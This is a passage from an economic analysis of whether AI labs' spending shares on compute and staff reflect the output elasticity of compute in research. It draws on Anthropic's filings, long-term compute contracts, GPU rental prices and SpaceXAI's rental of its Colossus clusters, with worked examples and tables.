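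Whether the restriction affects the lab's choices depends on how much other money it has. Suppose a lab would like to spend 70% of its budget on compute. If it has 40 to spend as it likes and 40 that can go only to compute, it will want to spend 56 on compute. It can spend all the restricted money and add 16 of the unrestricted money, so the restriction changes nothing. If it has only 20 of unrestricted money and 60 for compute, it has to spend 60 on compute or leave some of the money unused. If it spends everything, its compute share is 75%, above the elasticity of 70% (assuming the elasticity is constant).

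Broadcom's guarantee probably makes compute cheaper, because lenders accept a lower interest rate when a large company backs the debt. If that saving reaches Anthropic as lower rent, it needs no correction, because Anthropic's accounts already include the lower rent. A warrant may need a correction, because its value may never appear on the invoice.

### Cheap capital and careless spending

Cheaper capital also affects labs that have no special deals with suppliers. It makes more research worth funding, so labs spend more on both compute and staff. It also reduces the cost of the two inputs unequally, with the larger reduction for the one that has more of its cost up front, usually compute. Suppose $100 of chips loses $25 of its value in a year. Using the chips for that year costs $40 if capital costs 15% a year, and $30 if it costs 5%. Compute becomes 25% cheaper, while researchers, whom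 the lab pays as they work, cost almost the same as before.

This doesn't break the link between shares and elasticities. If compute is 70% of the lab's spending and σ is 1, the lab buys a third more compute and the share stays at 70%. If σ is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's baseline, the share rises to 79%, but the elasticity rises with it. However, the accounts have to include the cost of capital. Rent normally includes it, but a lab that owns its chips might record only the $25 of depreciation. Its compute share would then be too low, though the error would be smaller when capital was cheap.

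Plentiful money can also lead to waste. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Michael Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. He argued that managers often spend this money on expansion instead of returning it to shareholders, because running a larger firm brings them more power and pay. One of his main examples was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration when the returns no longer covered the cost of capital.

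The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that state-owned firms in socialist economies had a "soft budget constraint" because their managers expected the government to cover any losses. If a lab's suppliers own part of it and depend on its orders, the lab might similarly expect them to rescue it from a bad investment.

Waste distorts the shares only if it affects one input more than the other, since equal proportional waste on both cancels out. If the last chip is worth 20% less than it costs and the last researcher is worth their full pay, a recorded compute share of 70% should be 65%, as with a 20% rebate. The firms Kornai described were eager to invest, which would suggest more waste on compute. Kornai also argued that a soft budget makes firms less sensitive to prices. This would be a bigger problem for the method, because a lab that ignores prices has no reason to balance its spending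 so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much output as the last dollar spent on staff.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders do not expect a rescue. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in early 2026 that if the company bought compute for the growth it expected and that growth came even a year late, "then you go bankrupt". An executive may have reasons to sound prudent in public, but the manager of a firm with a soft budget would not usually talk this way.

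A high stock price may instead inflate the staff share of spending, because a lab can pay employees in overpriced stock. Suppose a lab spends 70 on compute and 30 on staff, and half of the staff spending is stock that employees accept at the market price but the lab's founders think is worth 20% less. By the founders' valuation, staff cost only 27, and the compute share is 72% instead of 70%. But if the lab can also sell overpriced stock to investors and buy chips with the cash, both inputs are cheaper and the spending shares need no correction. Stock pay therefore inflates the staff share only if employees value the stock more highly than investors do, or if the lab can't sell investors as much stock as it wants at the market price.

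### Whether money limits Anthropic at all

Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. In the first half of that year, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, and about $3.15 billion on personnel. At that rate, its cash would have covered both for more than five years, even with no revenue. The interest alone came to more than $1 billion in half a year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Two years of such interest could have paid 4,000 researchers $1 million each for a year's work. It is hard to believe that Anthropic hired fewer researchers than it wanted because it couldn't afford more.

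Even so, Anthropic can't treat money as unlimited. Its compute contracts could total $807 billion by Muppidi and Hirsch's count, and it may have to pay for some of that capacity whether or not it uses it. It also has a $15 billion bank credit line and can raise up to $77 billion more by issuing convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. A company that arranges so much finance while holding so much cash presumably expects to need the money later. If so, spending a dollar now costs Anthropic more than a dollar, but this applies equally to spending on chips and salaries.

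A lab with unlimited money would still meet the least-cost condition, under which input prices are proportional to marginal products, because it would keep buying each input until the last unit added research worth exactly its price. Great wealth therefore doesn't make spending shares wrong as estimates of the output elasticities.

Spending shares can misstate the elasticities when a lab can't get an input quickly at the recorded price, however much money it has. Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to secure enough computing power as a major risk, and the company may also be short of experienced researchers. Suppose a rich lab has a recorded compute share of 70% and a staff wedge of 0.45, as in the earlier hiring example. If it can get all the chips it wants, the implied elasticity of compute is 0.62. If another chip would also be worth 30% more than its price, the implied elasticity is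 0.68, close to the recorded share, because the two shortages largely offset each other.

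## Anthropic's long-term compute contracts

Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill for 2026 depends largely on prices and forecasts from 2024 and 2025. The output elasticity of compute depends on what another chip would add to research now. Anthropic's compute share is therefore too low an estimate of the elasticity if chips have become more valuable to its research since it signed its contracts, and too high if they have become less valuable.

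### This year's expense and the next decade's commitments

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, by the article's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Personnel cost about $3.15 billion in the same period, so compute made up about 65% of the combined spending. The personnel figure is imperfect because it includes salespeople and omits some stock pay. If half of the recorded personnel expense was for research staff, compute's share was 79%.

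Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this in future years. The table gives the terms of four large agreements described in its October prospectus. TPUs are AI chips that Google designed.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
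| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases, with capacity arriving from 2026 | Only on a default |

The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay contracts, which require a minimum payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a September draft of its prospectus, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). About 80% of the $518 billion in that draft was non-cancelable or due regardless of use.

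Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases such as Broadcom's, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Leases it had signed but not yet begun grew faster, from about $50 billion to $321 billion, Hindustan Times reported. In an amended filing in early November, purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion, about half of it for the years before 2031, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

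None of these totals belongs in a current spending share. Anthropic records an expense when a supplier makes compute available, and chips that arrive in 2030 contribute nothing to research in 2026. Even the nearest commitments would distort the share, because they cover next year's chips while the payroll figure covers this year's staff. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion. If two thirds of that went to research, comparing it with Anthropic's payroll at its third-quarter rate would give a compute share of about 87%.

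The recorded expense can also omit part of the cost of compute. If Anthropic treats the Broadcom leases as a form of borrowing, US accounting rules require it to record the interest separately from compute expense. At 6% a year over five years, interest would make up about 14% of the payments to Broadcom, so a compute share based on compute expense alone would be too low.

### Compute as a quasi-fixed input

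In *Productivity Measurement with Adjustments for Variations in Capacity Utilization and Other Forms of Temporary Equilibrium* (1986), the economists Ernst Berndt and Melvyn Fuss worked out how to measure productivity when a firm has quasi-fixed inputs, which it can't adjust quickly. A factory that loses half its orders still has all its machines, but an extra machine would be worth less to it than before. Berndt and Fuss therefore kept the full quantity of the quasi-fixed input in their calculations and replaced its market price with its shadow value, which is what an extra unit is worth to the firm.

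Contracted compute fits this description. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute expense rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company said its compute did not vary with demand within each period, so revenue grew much faster than capacity.

Suppose that contracts fix a lab's compute at C but that it can hire freely. It still chooses staff so that w = μ × MPL, where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. It no longer chooses compute, so the contract price r need not equal μ × MPC. Call that product z, the shadow value of compute. The steps of the original derivation then give:

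εC / (εC + εL) = zC / (zC + wL)

The accounts give the same expression with r in place of z. Suppose a lab spends 70 on compute, at a contract price of $3 per chip-hour, and 30 on staff. Its compute share is 70%. If another chip-hour would add only $2 worth of research, the lab's compute is worth 70 × 2/3, or about 47. The implied elasticity is then 47 / (47 + 30), or 0.61. If another chip-hour would add $4.50 worth, the compute is worth 105 and the elasticity is 0.78. The last column of the table assumes constant elasticities.

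| Shadow value per chip-hour | Compute wedge | Implied compute elasticity | Effect of ten times the research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | −0.50 | 0.54 | 2.9-fold |
| $2.00 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 2.5-fold |
| $3.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0-fold |
| $4.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.7-fold |
| $6.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.5-fold |

The shadow value falls below the contract price when a lab has overestimated how much compute it will need. A take-or-pay contract can make the difference very large, because a lab that hasn't reached its minimum commitment pays nothing extra to use another chip-hour. It will therefore run experiments that add almost nothing, even though it still records an average cost of $3 or more for each chip-hour it uses.

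The shadow value of compute, which is what one more chip-hour is worth to the lab, rises above the contract price when compute turns out to be more useful than the lab expected and new capacity takes a year to arrive. If the lab can immediately rent more chips at a higher price, it will do so until another chip-hour is worth only that price. If suppliers have no more chips to rent, the shadow value can rise further.

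### GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2026

Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, show how quickly a contract price can become outdated. The table gives the middle half of one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The November 2026 figure is instead the median list price for reserved H100s in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). It is only roughly comparable with the other figures because Sarı's index combines contracts of different lengths and excludes negotiated deals.

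The last two columns apply to two labs, each with a recorded compute share of 70%, on the assumption that the current market price equals the shadow value. One lab signed a long contract in early 2023 at $3.05 an hour, and the other signed in October 2025 at $1.70. Each price is the midpoint of the range at the time.

| Period | Price of a new H100 contract ($ per hour) | Implied compute elasticity, contract from early 2023 | Implied compute elasticity, contract from October 2025 |
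|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 0.70 | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 0.64 | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 0.60 | – |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| November 2026 | 3.26 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

From 2023 to late 2025, compute prices fell by more than 40%, so a lab with an old contract was paying more than the market rate. Prices then recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists soaring demand for Claude among the causes, so Anthropic helped raise the prices it now pays for additional chips. From February to April 2026, H100 rentals without a commitment were sold out.

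The H100's hourly price rose from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August, and customers with fixed-price contracts from the previous two years were then paying less than the market rate, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported that the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 in October.

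Price trackers agree on the direction of these changes but not on their size, particularly for newer chips. World Journal's figures show the price of Nvidia's newer B200 rising by roughly 10–20% between January and August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a different data company, which found that prices had risen by 120% for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 by October. The trackers cover different suppliers and kinds of rental, so a forecaster could get quite different wedges from them.

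If Anthropic bought compute 12 to 18 months ahead for the third quarter of 2026, it did so when one-year H100 contracts cost roughly $1.75 to $1.95 an hour, about 40% below August's price of nearly $3. This comparison is loose because Anthropic also relies heavily on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and has not published what it pays per hour for each.

OpenAI's 2024 budget may have had the opposite error. If the company was still paying early-2023 prices at the end of 2024, and could have bought or given up chips at the market price, its adjusted compute share of 74% would imply an elasticity of about 0.65. The gap between its budget and the commenter's guesses would shrink from a factor of 7 to a little under 5. But if OpenAI was already short of chips in 2024, an extra chip may have been worth well over the market price to its research.

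### The cost of Anthropic's last chips

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It has a reason to emphasize this, because it is asking investors to accept hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. Its willingness to pay higher prices is better evidence of the constraint. In the third quarter of 2026, it attributed an operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity from short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements. It expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

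Anthropic's total compute expense that quarter was $9.9 billion, more than in the first half of the year. If that includes all $5 billion spent on short-term capacity, such capacity accounted for about half of the expense. (It may include part of the SpaceXAI agreement, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027.) The average price in Anthropic's accounts then combines older, lower prices with the price of the last chips it added. Since Anthropic can still buy more at the short-term price, a forecaster should value the contracted hours at that price too.

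Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium it pays for short-term capacity, and evidence from the wider market varies. SMM reported in *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) that a server with eight H100s in China rented for about 15% more on a one-year lease than on contracts of four to five years, but warned that the terms weren't fully comparable. Sarı's list prices for on-demand chips were 20% above reserved prices for the H100 and 86% above for Nvidia's B300, but the prices came partly from different providers. Dwarkesh (2026) estimates in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that labs pay about twice the rate of ordinary immediate rentals for large, secure blocks of compute.

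The table shows what such premiums would mean for a lab with a recorded compute share of 70% and Anthropic's third-quarter mixture of contracts.

| Premium for short-term compute | Compute wedge | Implied compute elasticity | Effect of ten times the research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0-fold |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.9-fold |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.7-fold |

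The compute wedge is only about half the premium because the accounts already record half of the compute at the higher price. A premium of around 50% seems plausible given how much H100 prices rose after Anthropic would have signed its contracts. If staff had no wedge, Anthropic's compute share would then understate the elasticity of compute by about four percentage points. If researchers were worth 45% more than their recorded pay, as in the earlier hiring example, the staff wedge would outweigh the compute wedge and the implied elasticity of compute would be 0.67.

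### Whether the shortage reaches research

Anthropic describes its compute shortage as a problem in serving customers, and a lab could have that problem even if its researchers had all the chips they could use well. But the company also says it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If it can move chips freely between customers and research, a shortage in one use affects the other.

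Let G(S) be the profit from using S chip-hours to serve customers, before the cost of the chips, and V the money value of a unit of research effort. A lab with a fixed total of chip-hours does best when the last one is worth the same in both uses:

V × MPC = G′(S)

Suppose one more chip-hour would earn $4.50 from customers but add only $3 worth of research. The lab gains by moving hours from research to customers. As it moves more hours, the experiments it gives up become more valuable and the requests it serves become less profitable, until one more chip-hour is worth, say, $4 in either use. Strong customer demand has then raised the shadow value of research compute from $3 to $4, even if nothing about the research has changed.

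Short-term capacity can free chips for research in the same way, even if it is unsuitable for training large models, because Anthropic can serve customers on rented chips and use its contracted clusters for training. Moving chips from serving to training isn't always easy, since a large training run needs many closely connected chips for weeks, and software for one kind of chip may not run well on another. Customer demand also varies over the day. If Anthropic runs out of capacity only at busy times, researchers could still have plenty of chips at night, and an average research chip-hour would be worth less than the peak-time price.

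Anthropic's division of its compute suggests that it valued research chips highly. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, its spending on compute for paying customers rose 2.3-fold, while its spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Paying customers' share of the total fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though they wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply. Each dollar spent on serving them brought in $6.84 of revenue on average. An additional dollar would have brought in less, but if it would have earned even $2 after other costs, Anthropic's decision to spend it on research instead implies that research compute was worth at least twice its recorded cost to Anthropic.

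This inference fails if Anthropic sets aside a fixed fraction of its compute for research regardless of demand. Dwarkesh argues that labs prefer not to devote more and more of their compute to customers, because they see revenue from current models as a way to pay for training better ones. A lab that protects research might give it more chips than its researchers can use well. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between research and customers.

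Some of Anthropic's other choices are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. A company without enough capacity would normally raise its prices, but Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. It also kept offering free access to Claude. Moving all the compute used for free access to research in the first half of the year could have given researchers up to 11% more compute. Competition with OpenAI might explain both decisions, since a lab that is short of chips today may still want to keep customers for when more arrive. The shortage probably affects research, but these choices are a reason to doubt that the compute wedge is much larger than the premium for short-term capacity suggests.

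### Whether forecasting errors average out

A defender of spending shares could reply that Anthropic's contracts were efficient when it signed them. A lab that doesn't know what compute will be worth in 18 months will sign contracts until the price equals the value it expects. It will sometimes pay too much and sometimes too little, but its average compute share over many years should be close to the elasticity. Schreyer and Zinni's study of 20 countries gave some support to this kind of long-run average.

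Fear of bankruptcy might seem to undermine the argument, because it can make a lab pay less for compute than the compute is worth on average. As the newsletter OnlyCFO (2026) points out, Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can reduce its compute obligations. Having too much compute could ruin the company, while having too little would only slow it down. Suppose a chip-hour is equally likely to be worth $2 or $6 when it arrives. A lab that cared only about its average profit would pay up to $4. If a dollar matters three times as much to the lab in the bad case, it will pay at most (3 × $2 + $6) / 4, or $3.

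The average shadow value of compute is then a third above the contract price. But if the lab spends 70 on compute and 30 on staff, the implied elasticity of compute is 0.61 in the bad case and 0.82 in the good one, which averages to 0.72, close to the recorded share of 0.70. So even when a lab is quite cautious about signing contracts, its long-run average spending share stays close to the average elasticity.

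Anthropic's history is too short for such an average to be reliable. The price of one-year H100 contracts mostly fell for more than two years and then rose for about a year, so a lab that expected steady prices would have made the same error several times in a row. Anthropic's compute spending also grew so fast that a total for 2025 and 2026 mostly reflects 2026. It spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If research took two thirds of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter, compute's share of spending on research compute and personnel rose from 65% to 79% within months.

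Growth can also cause an error that doesn't average out. A chip usually becomes less valuable as better ones appear, while the rent in a long contract may stay the same. Suppose a lab pays $3 per chip-hour throughout a five-year contract, while the value of a chip-hour falls by $0.50 a year, from $4 in the first year to $2 in the fifth. A lab of constant size has equal numbers of chips in each contract year, so the average shadow value equals the price. But Dwarkesh estimates that labs' compute triples every year. At that rate, about two thirds of the chips are in their first year, and the average shadow value is about $3.75. A recorded compute share of 70% would then imply an elasticity of about 0.75. The error would last as long as the lab kept growing that fast, even if it forecast every price correctly.

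## SpaceXAI's reserved clusters and the renting out of spare capacity

Anthropic probably gets most of its short-term compute from a rival, SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI built large clusters for its own Grok models and began renting them out in May 2026. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.58 billion, according to *SpaceX-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net. One customer provided 34.5% of it, and Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. That share comes to $5.0 billion, the same amount that Anthropic attributed to short-term capacity that quarter.

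A lab with this many spare chips may have been paying for compute that added nothing to its research. Whether that makes its compute share too high depends on why the chips were spare.

### SpaceXAI's clusters and tenants

Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, and SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, gives construction times of 122 days for that cluster and 91 days for the first part of Colossus II, compared with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center. By the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had computing power equal to about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly half as much as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them* cites a New York Times report that Colossus used less than half of its capacity during 2025.

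The table lists the rental deals. The original Anthropic terms come from SpaceX's prospectus, and the enlarged ones from Infobae's summary of Anthropic's filing. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) gives the price and size of the Google deal, and Virginia Business gives its exit terms. Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* is the source for the deal with the AI startup Reflection.

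| Customer | GPUs | Monthly fee | Period | Exit on 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original terms | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | Either side, after three months |
| Anthropic, enlarged terms | – | About $3.1 billion from December 2026 | Until 2029 | Anthropic, from January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | Either side, after December 2026 |
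| Reflection | – | $150 million | From July 2026 | – |

Anthropic's original fee works out to about $5.30 per GPU-hour and Google's to about $11.50. Google may be paying more for newer chips, since Anthropic's share includes the older Colossus 1. Both fees also cover other equipment. The New York Times reports that Google pays around $800 million a month, which is less than its full fee. Google can pay proportionally less if SpaceX delivers fewer GPUs than it promised, so the lower payment could mean that SpaceX had delivered about 96,000 GPUs.

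The notice period also lets SpaceX take its chips back. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for its own models but could reallocate the chips it rents out to internal projects. Musk wrote on X in May 2026 that SpaceX might need them back if compute became very scarce.

### Why labs hold more chips than they use

The chips in a large training run must be similar and closely connected. SpaceX had planned to join Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away, but data took too long to travel between them and the older chips slowed down the newer ones, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. Spare chips in several places are therefore a poor substitute for one large block, and a lab that plans a big run may keep a block free until the run can start. Colossus 1 could still serve customers, which doesn't require so many chips to work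 together. Anthropic rented it mainly for that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

Customer demand is also uneven. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic counted subscribers' use more heavily against their limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both Europe and America were at work (Alderson 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). A lab with enough chips for those hours has more than it needs at night. Annual demand is even harder to predict. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth that year and was on course for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

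Finally, labs add compute in large units. Colossus 1 alone has about 220,000 GPUs. Suppose a lab's need for compute triples every year, and each January it opens a cluster big enough to last through December. The lab needs only a third of the cluster on the first day and an average of 61% over the year. Low utilization (the fraction of capacity in use) therefore doesn't prove that a lab has wasted money.

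### Unavoidable idleness

Some chips in any cluster are idle because they are under repair, standing by to replace failed ones or waiting for the next job. Suppose a quarter of a lab's chips are always idle for these reasons. The lab spends $30 million on staff and $70 million on compute at $3 per chip-hour. It pays for 23.3 million chip-hours but can use only 17.5 million, so each usable hour costs $4.

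If the elasticity of compute is 0.70, the compute share of 70% is correct. Buying 1% more chips costs $0.7 million and provides 1% more usable hours, which raises research effort by 0.7%. Hiring 1% more staff costs $0.3 million and raises research effort by 0.3%. A million dollars buys a 1% increase in research effort either way, so the lab has no reason to change its mix.

If a fraction u of purchased chips is usable, one more purchased chip adds u × MPC to research effort, and the price of usable compute is r/u. The original derivation still holds with r/u in place of r, and total spending on compute is the same whether we count purchased chips at r or usable chips at r/u.

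Slow chips have the same effect as idle ones. Bug.hr cites a report by The Information that Colossus achieved about 11% of its chips' theoretical computing speed, compared with about 40% at rival labs. A chip can run all day and still reach only 11% if it spends most of its time waiting for data. At 11%, each useful calculation costs about 3.6 times as much as at a rival. If a lab expects this when it buys the chips, its compute share still equals the elasticity. If it finds out afterward, the chips are worth less to it than they cost, and its compute share exceeds the elasticity.

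### Capacity held for later

A lab might also buy chips before it needs them, for a future product, for AI systems it expects to do research in a year or two, or for a training run that may never happen. Suppose 20 of the 70 it spends on compute pays for such chips, which stand idle. Today's research then uses 50 of compute and 30 of staff, so the implied elasticity of compute is 50/80, or 0.63 instead of 0.70. With constant elasticities, ten times as much research labor would multiply research effort by 2.4 instead of 2.0.

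The error would be the same if researchers used the reserved chips in the meantime. With O for the value of having a chip-hour's worth of capacity available later, the lab buys compute until:

V × MPC + O = r

If r is $3 and O is $0.86, the lab buys chips until another hour adds only $2.14 worth of research. Valuing all its compute at $2.14 an hour reduces the 70 to 50, as before. All the chips are in use, but some are running experiments that wouldn't justify buying them on their own.

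A lab that expects AI systems to soon take over much of its research has a reason to stockpile chips. The stockpile raises compute's share of the lab's spending, which makes its current research look more dependent on compute than it is. A forecaster who uses that share as the output elasticity of compute will underestimate how much automation would speed up research.

The commenter suggested stockpiling as one reason for the gap between the guessed elasticities and labs' budgets, but it could explain only part of the gap. If OpenAI had been holding half of its research compute in 2024 for later use, the gap would shrink from a factor of 7 to 3.5.

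### The opportunity cost of a spare chip

Once a lab can rent out its chips, the opportunity cost of keeping one for an hour is the rent the lab could have earned, regardless of what it paid for the chip. A lab that accounts for this keeps a chip for current research only if the research is worth at least the rent, so V × MPC equals the market rent for the last chip it keeps.

A forecaster then has to make two corrections, which move the compute share in opposite directions. The first is to subtract the cost of the chips the lab rents out, because the lab may record the rent as revenue and leave its compute costs unchanged. The second is to value the remaining chips at the market rent. The table shows both corrections for a lab that spends 70 on compute and 30 on staff and rents out chips that cost it 20.

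| Compute included | Value of compute | Compute share | Effect of ten times the research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, at cost | 70 | 70% | 2.0-fold |
| Chips the lab keeps, at cost | 50 | 63% | 2.4-fold |
| Chips the lab keeps, at a rent one third above cost | 67 | 69% | 2.0-fold |
| Chips the lab keeps, at a rent 75% above cost | 87.5 | 74% | 1.8-fold |

If SpaceXAI's chips cost it $3 an hour, the $5.30 an hour that Anthropic pays would put SpaceXAI close to the last row. SpaceXAI would then have had spare chips, but its compute share would still be below the output elasticity of compute, because the chips it kept had become so valuable.

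Musk seems to treat renting out compute as a serious source of revenue. *SpaceX-Aktie* reports that in 2026 he told employees that renting compute to competitors was more lucrative than using it for SpaceX's own products, and that revenue per GPU mattered more than AI benchmark scores. He also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job (Udinmwen (2026), *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). In November, the company disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator. The chips it rents to Reflection are Nvidia's recent GB300s, so it isn't renting out only old hardware.

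But revenue per GPU is a poor test for research, because experiments don't earn revenue when they run. If managers applied the test strictly, they would rent out chips even when the research those chips could do was worth more than the rent, and SpaceXAI's compute share would be too low for another reason.

xAI's behavior in 2025 suggests that a rental market alone is not enough to make a lab rent out its spare capacity. One-year H100 contracts cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that price, xAI could have earned about $1.5 billion a year from every 100,000 idle H100s, yet it reportedly left more than half of Colossus unused.

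### Obstacles to renting out chips

Rental contracts of this kind take months to start and end. Anthropic's capacity built up over May and June, and Google had to wait until the end of September for all of its chips. SpaceX needs three months to get any of them back. A lab with a six-week gap between training runs can't rent out its chips on these terms, so the opportunity cost of using them during the gap is close to zero, however high the market rent is.

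Security also makes spare capacity harder to rent out. A tenant has to trust the owner with its models and its customers' data, while the owner has to keep the tenant out of its own systems. This is easier when one tenant takes a whole building, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, than when the spare chips are scattered among machines the owner still uses. Some labs may also have no right to sublet. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so they might need a cloud provider's permission.

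Musk overcame any reluctance to help Anthropic, a rival he had called "evil" earlier in 2026, The Decoder reports. But the head of SpaceX's AI division told employees in November that they were falling behind Anthropic. A leading lab has more to lose from a rival's progress, and more to gain from keeping researchers away from one. If renting a chip-hour to a rival earned the leading lab $5 but lost it $2 worth of competitive advantage, the opportunity cost of using that chip-hour itself would be $3. It could avoid the $2 loss by renting to companies that don't compete with it.

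### Shortages and reserves at other labs

A lab that rents additional compute at high prices is unlikely to have many similar chips to spare. This applies to Anthropic and, more surprisingly, Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. It still needed SpaceX's GPUs, which it described as "bridge capacity" for business customers of its Gemini models, according to The Next Web. Since Google both buys and sells compute, market rents should be a good guide to what its chips are worth.

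Meta probably didn't have much spare capacity either. It owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but had recently signed large deals to rent more from Google, Oracle and the cloud provider CoreWeave. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had spare capacity. It expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. The increase could be a response to a shortage or preparation for later needs.

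Utilization data would help only if labs reported more than a single average. An idle fraction that stayed about the same as a lab grew would probably be unavoidable. A fraction that rose for months and then disappeared when a large training run began would suggest a reserve. If a lab spends 70 on compute and 30 on staff, and uses 45% of its chips when it could use 80%, the justified part of its compute spending is 70 × 45/80, or 39. The implied elasticity is then 39/(39 + 30), or 0.57.

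High utilization would be less informative, because researchers will find uses for chips that cost their team nothing. A lab could get a better measure by charging teams the market rent for each chip-hour and giving them a budget they could also spend on staff. If the teams then gave up many of their chips, the lab had been holding more chips than its current research justified.

The loss of Colossus 1 should have shown how much its chips had been contributing to SpaceXAI's research. Epoch AI puts the data center at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. If SpaceXAI's research had been using all its chips equally well, with a constant compute elasticity of 0.7, losing that many would have cut research effort by about 37%. If the Colossus 1 chips had been idle, the cut would have been close to zero. Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because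 SpaceXAI was expanding Colossus II at the same time, but SpaceXAI might be able to tell from its records of which experiments it delayed or canceled.

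## A 2026 estimate of self-sustaining AI progress that relies on spending shares

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that better AI systems would keep speeding up AI progress even if labs hired no more people and bought no more chips. In September 2026, they estimated that the feedback from AI systems to AI research was not yet strong enough to produce this, though it seemed to be strengthening. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* when they argue that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate depends on spending shares in two places, and an error in the shares matters far more in one than in the other.

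### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

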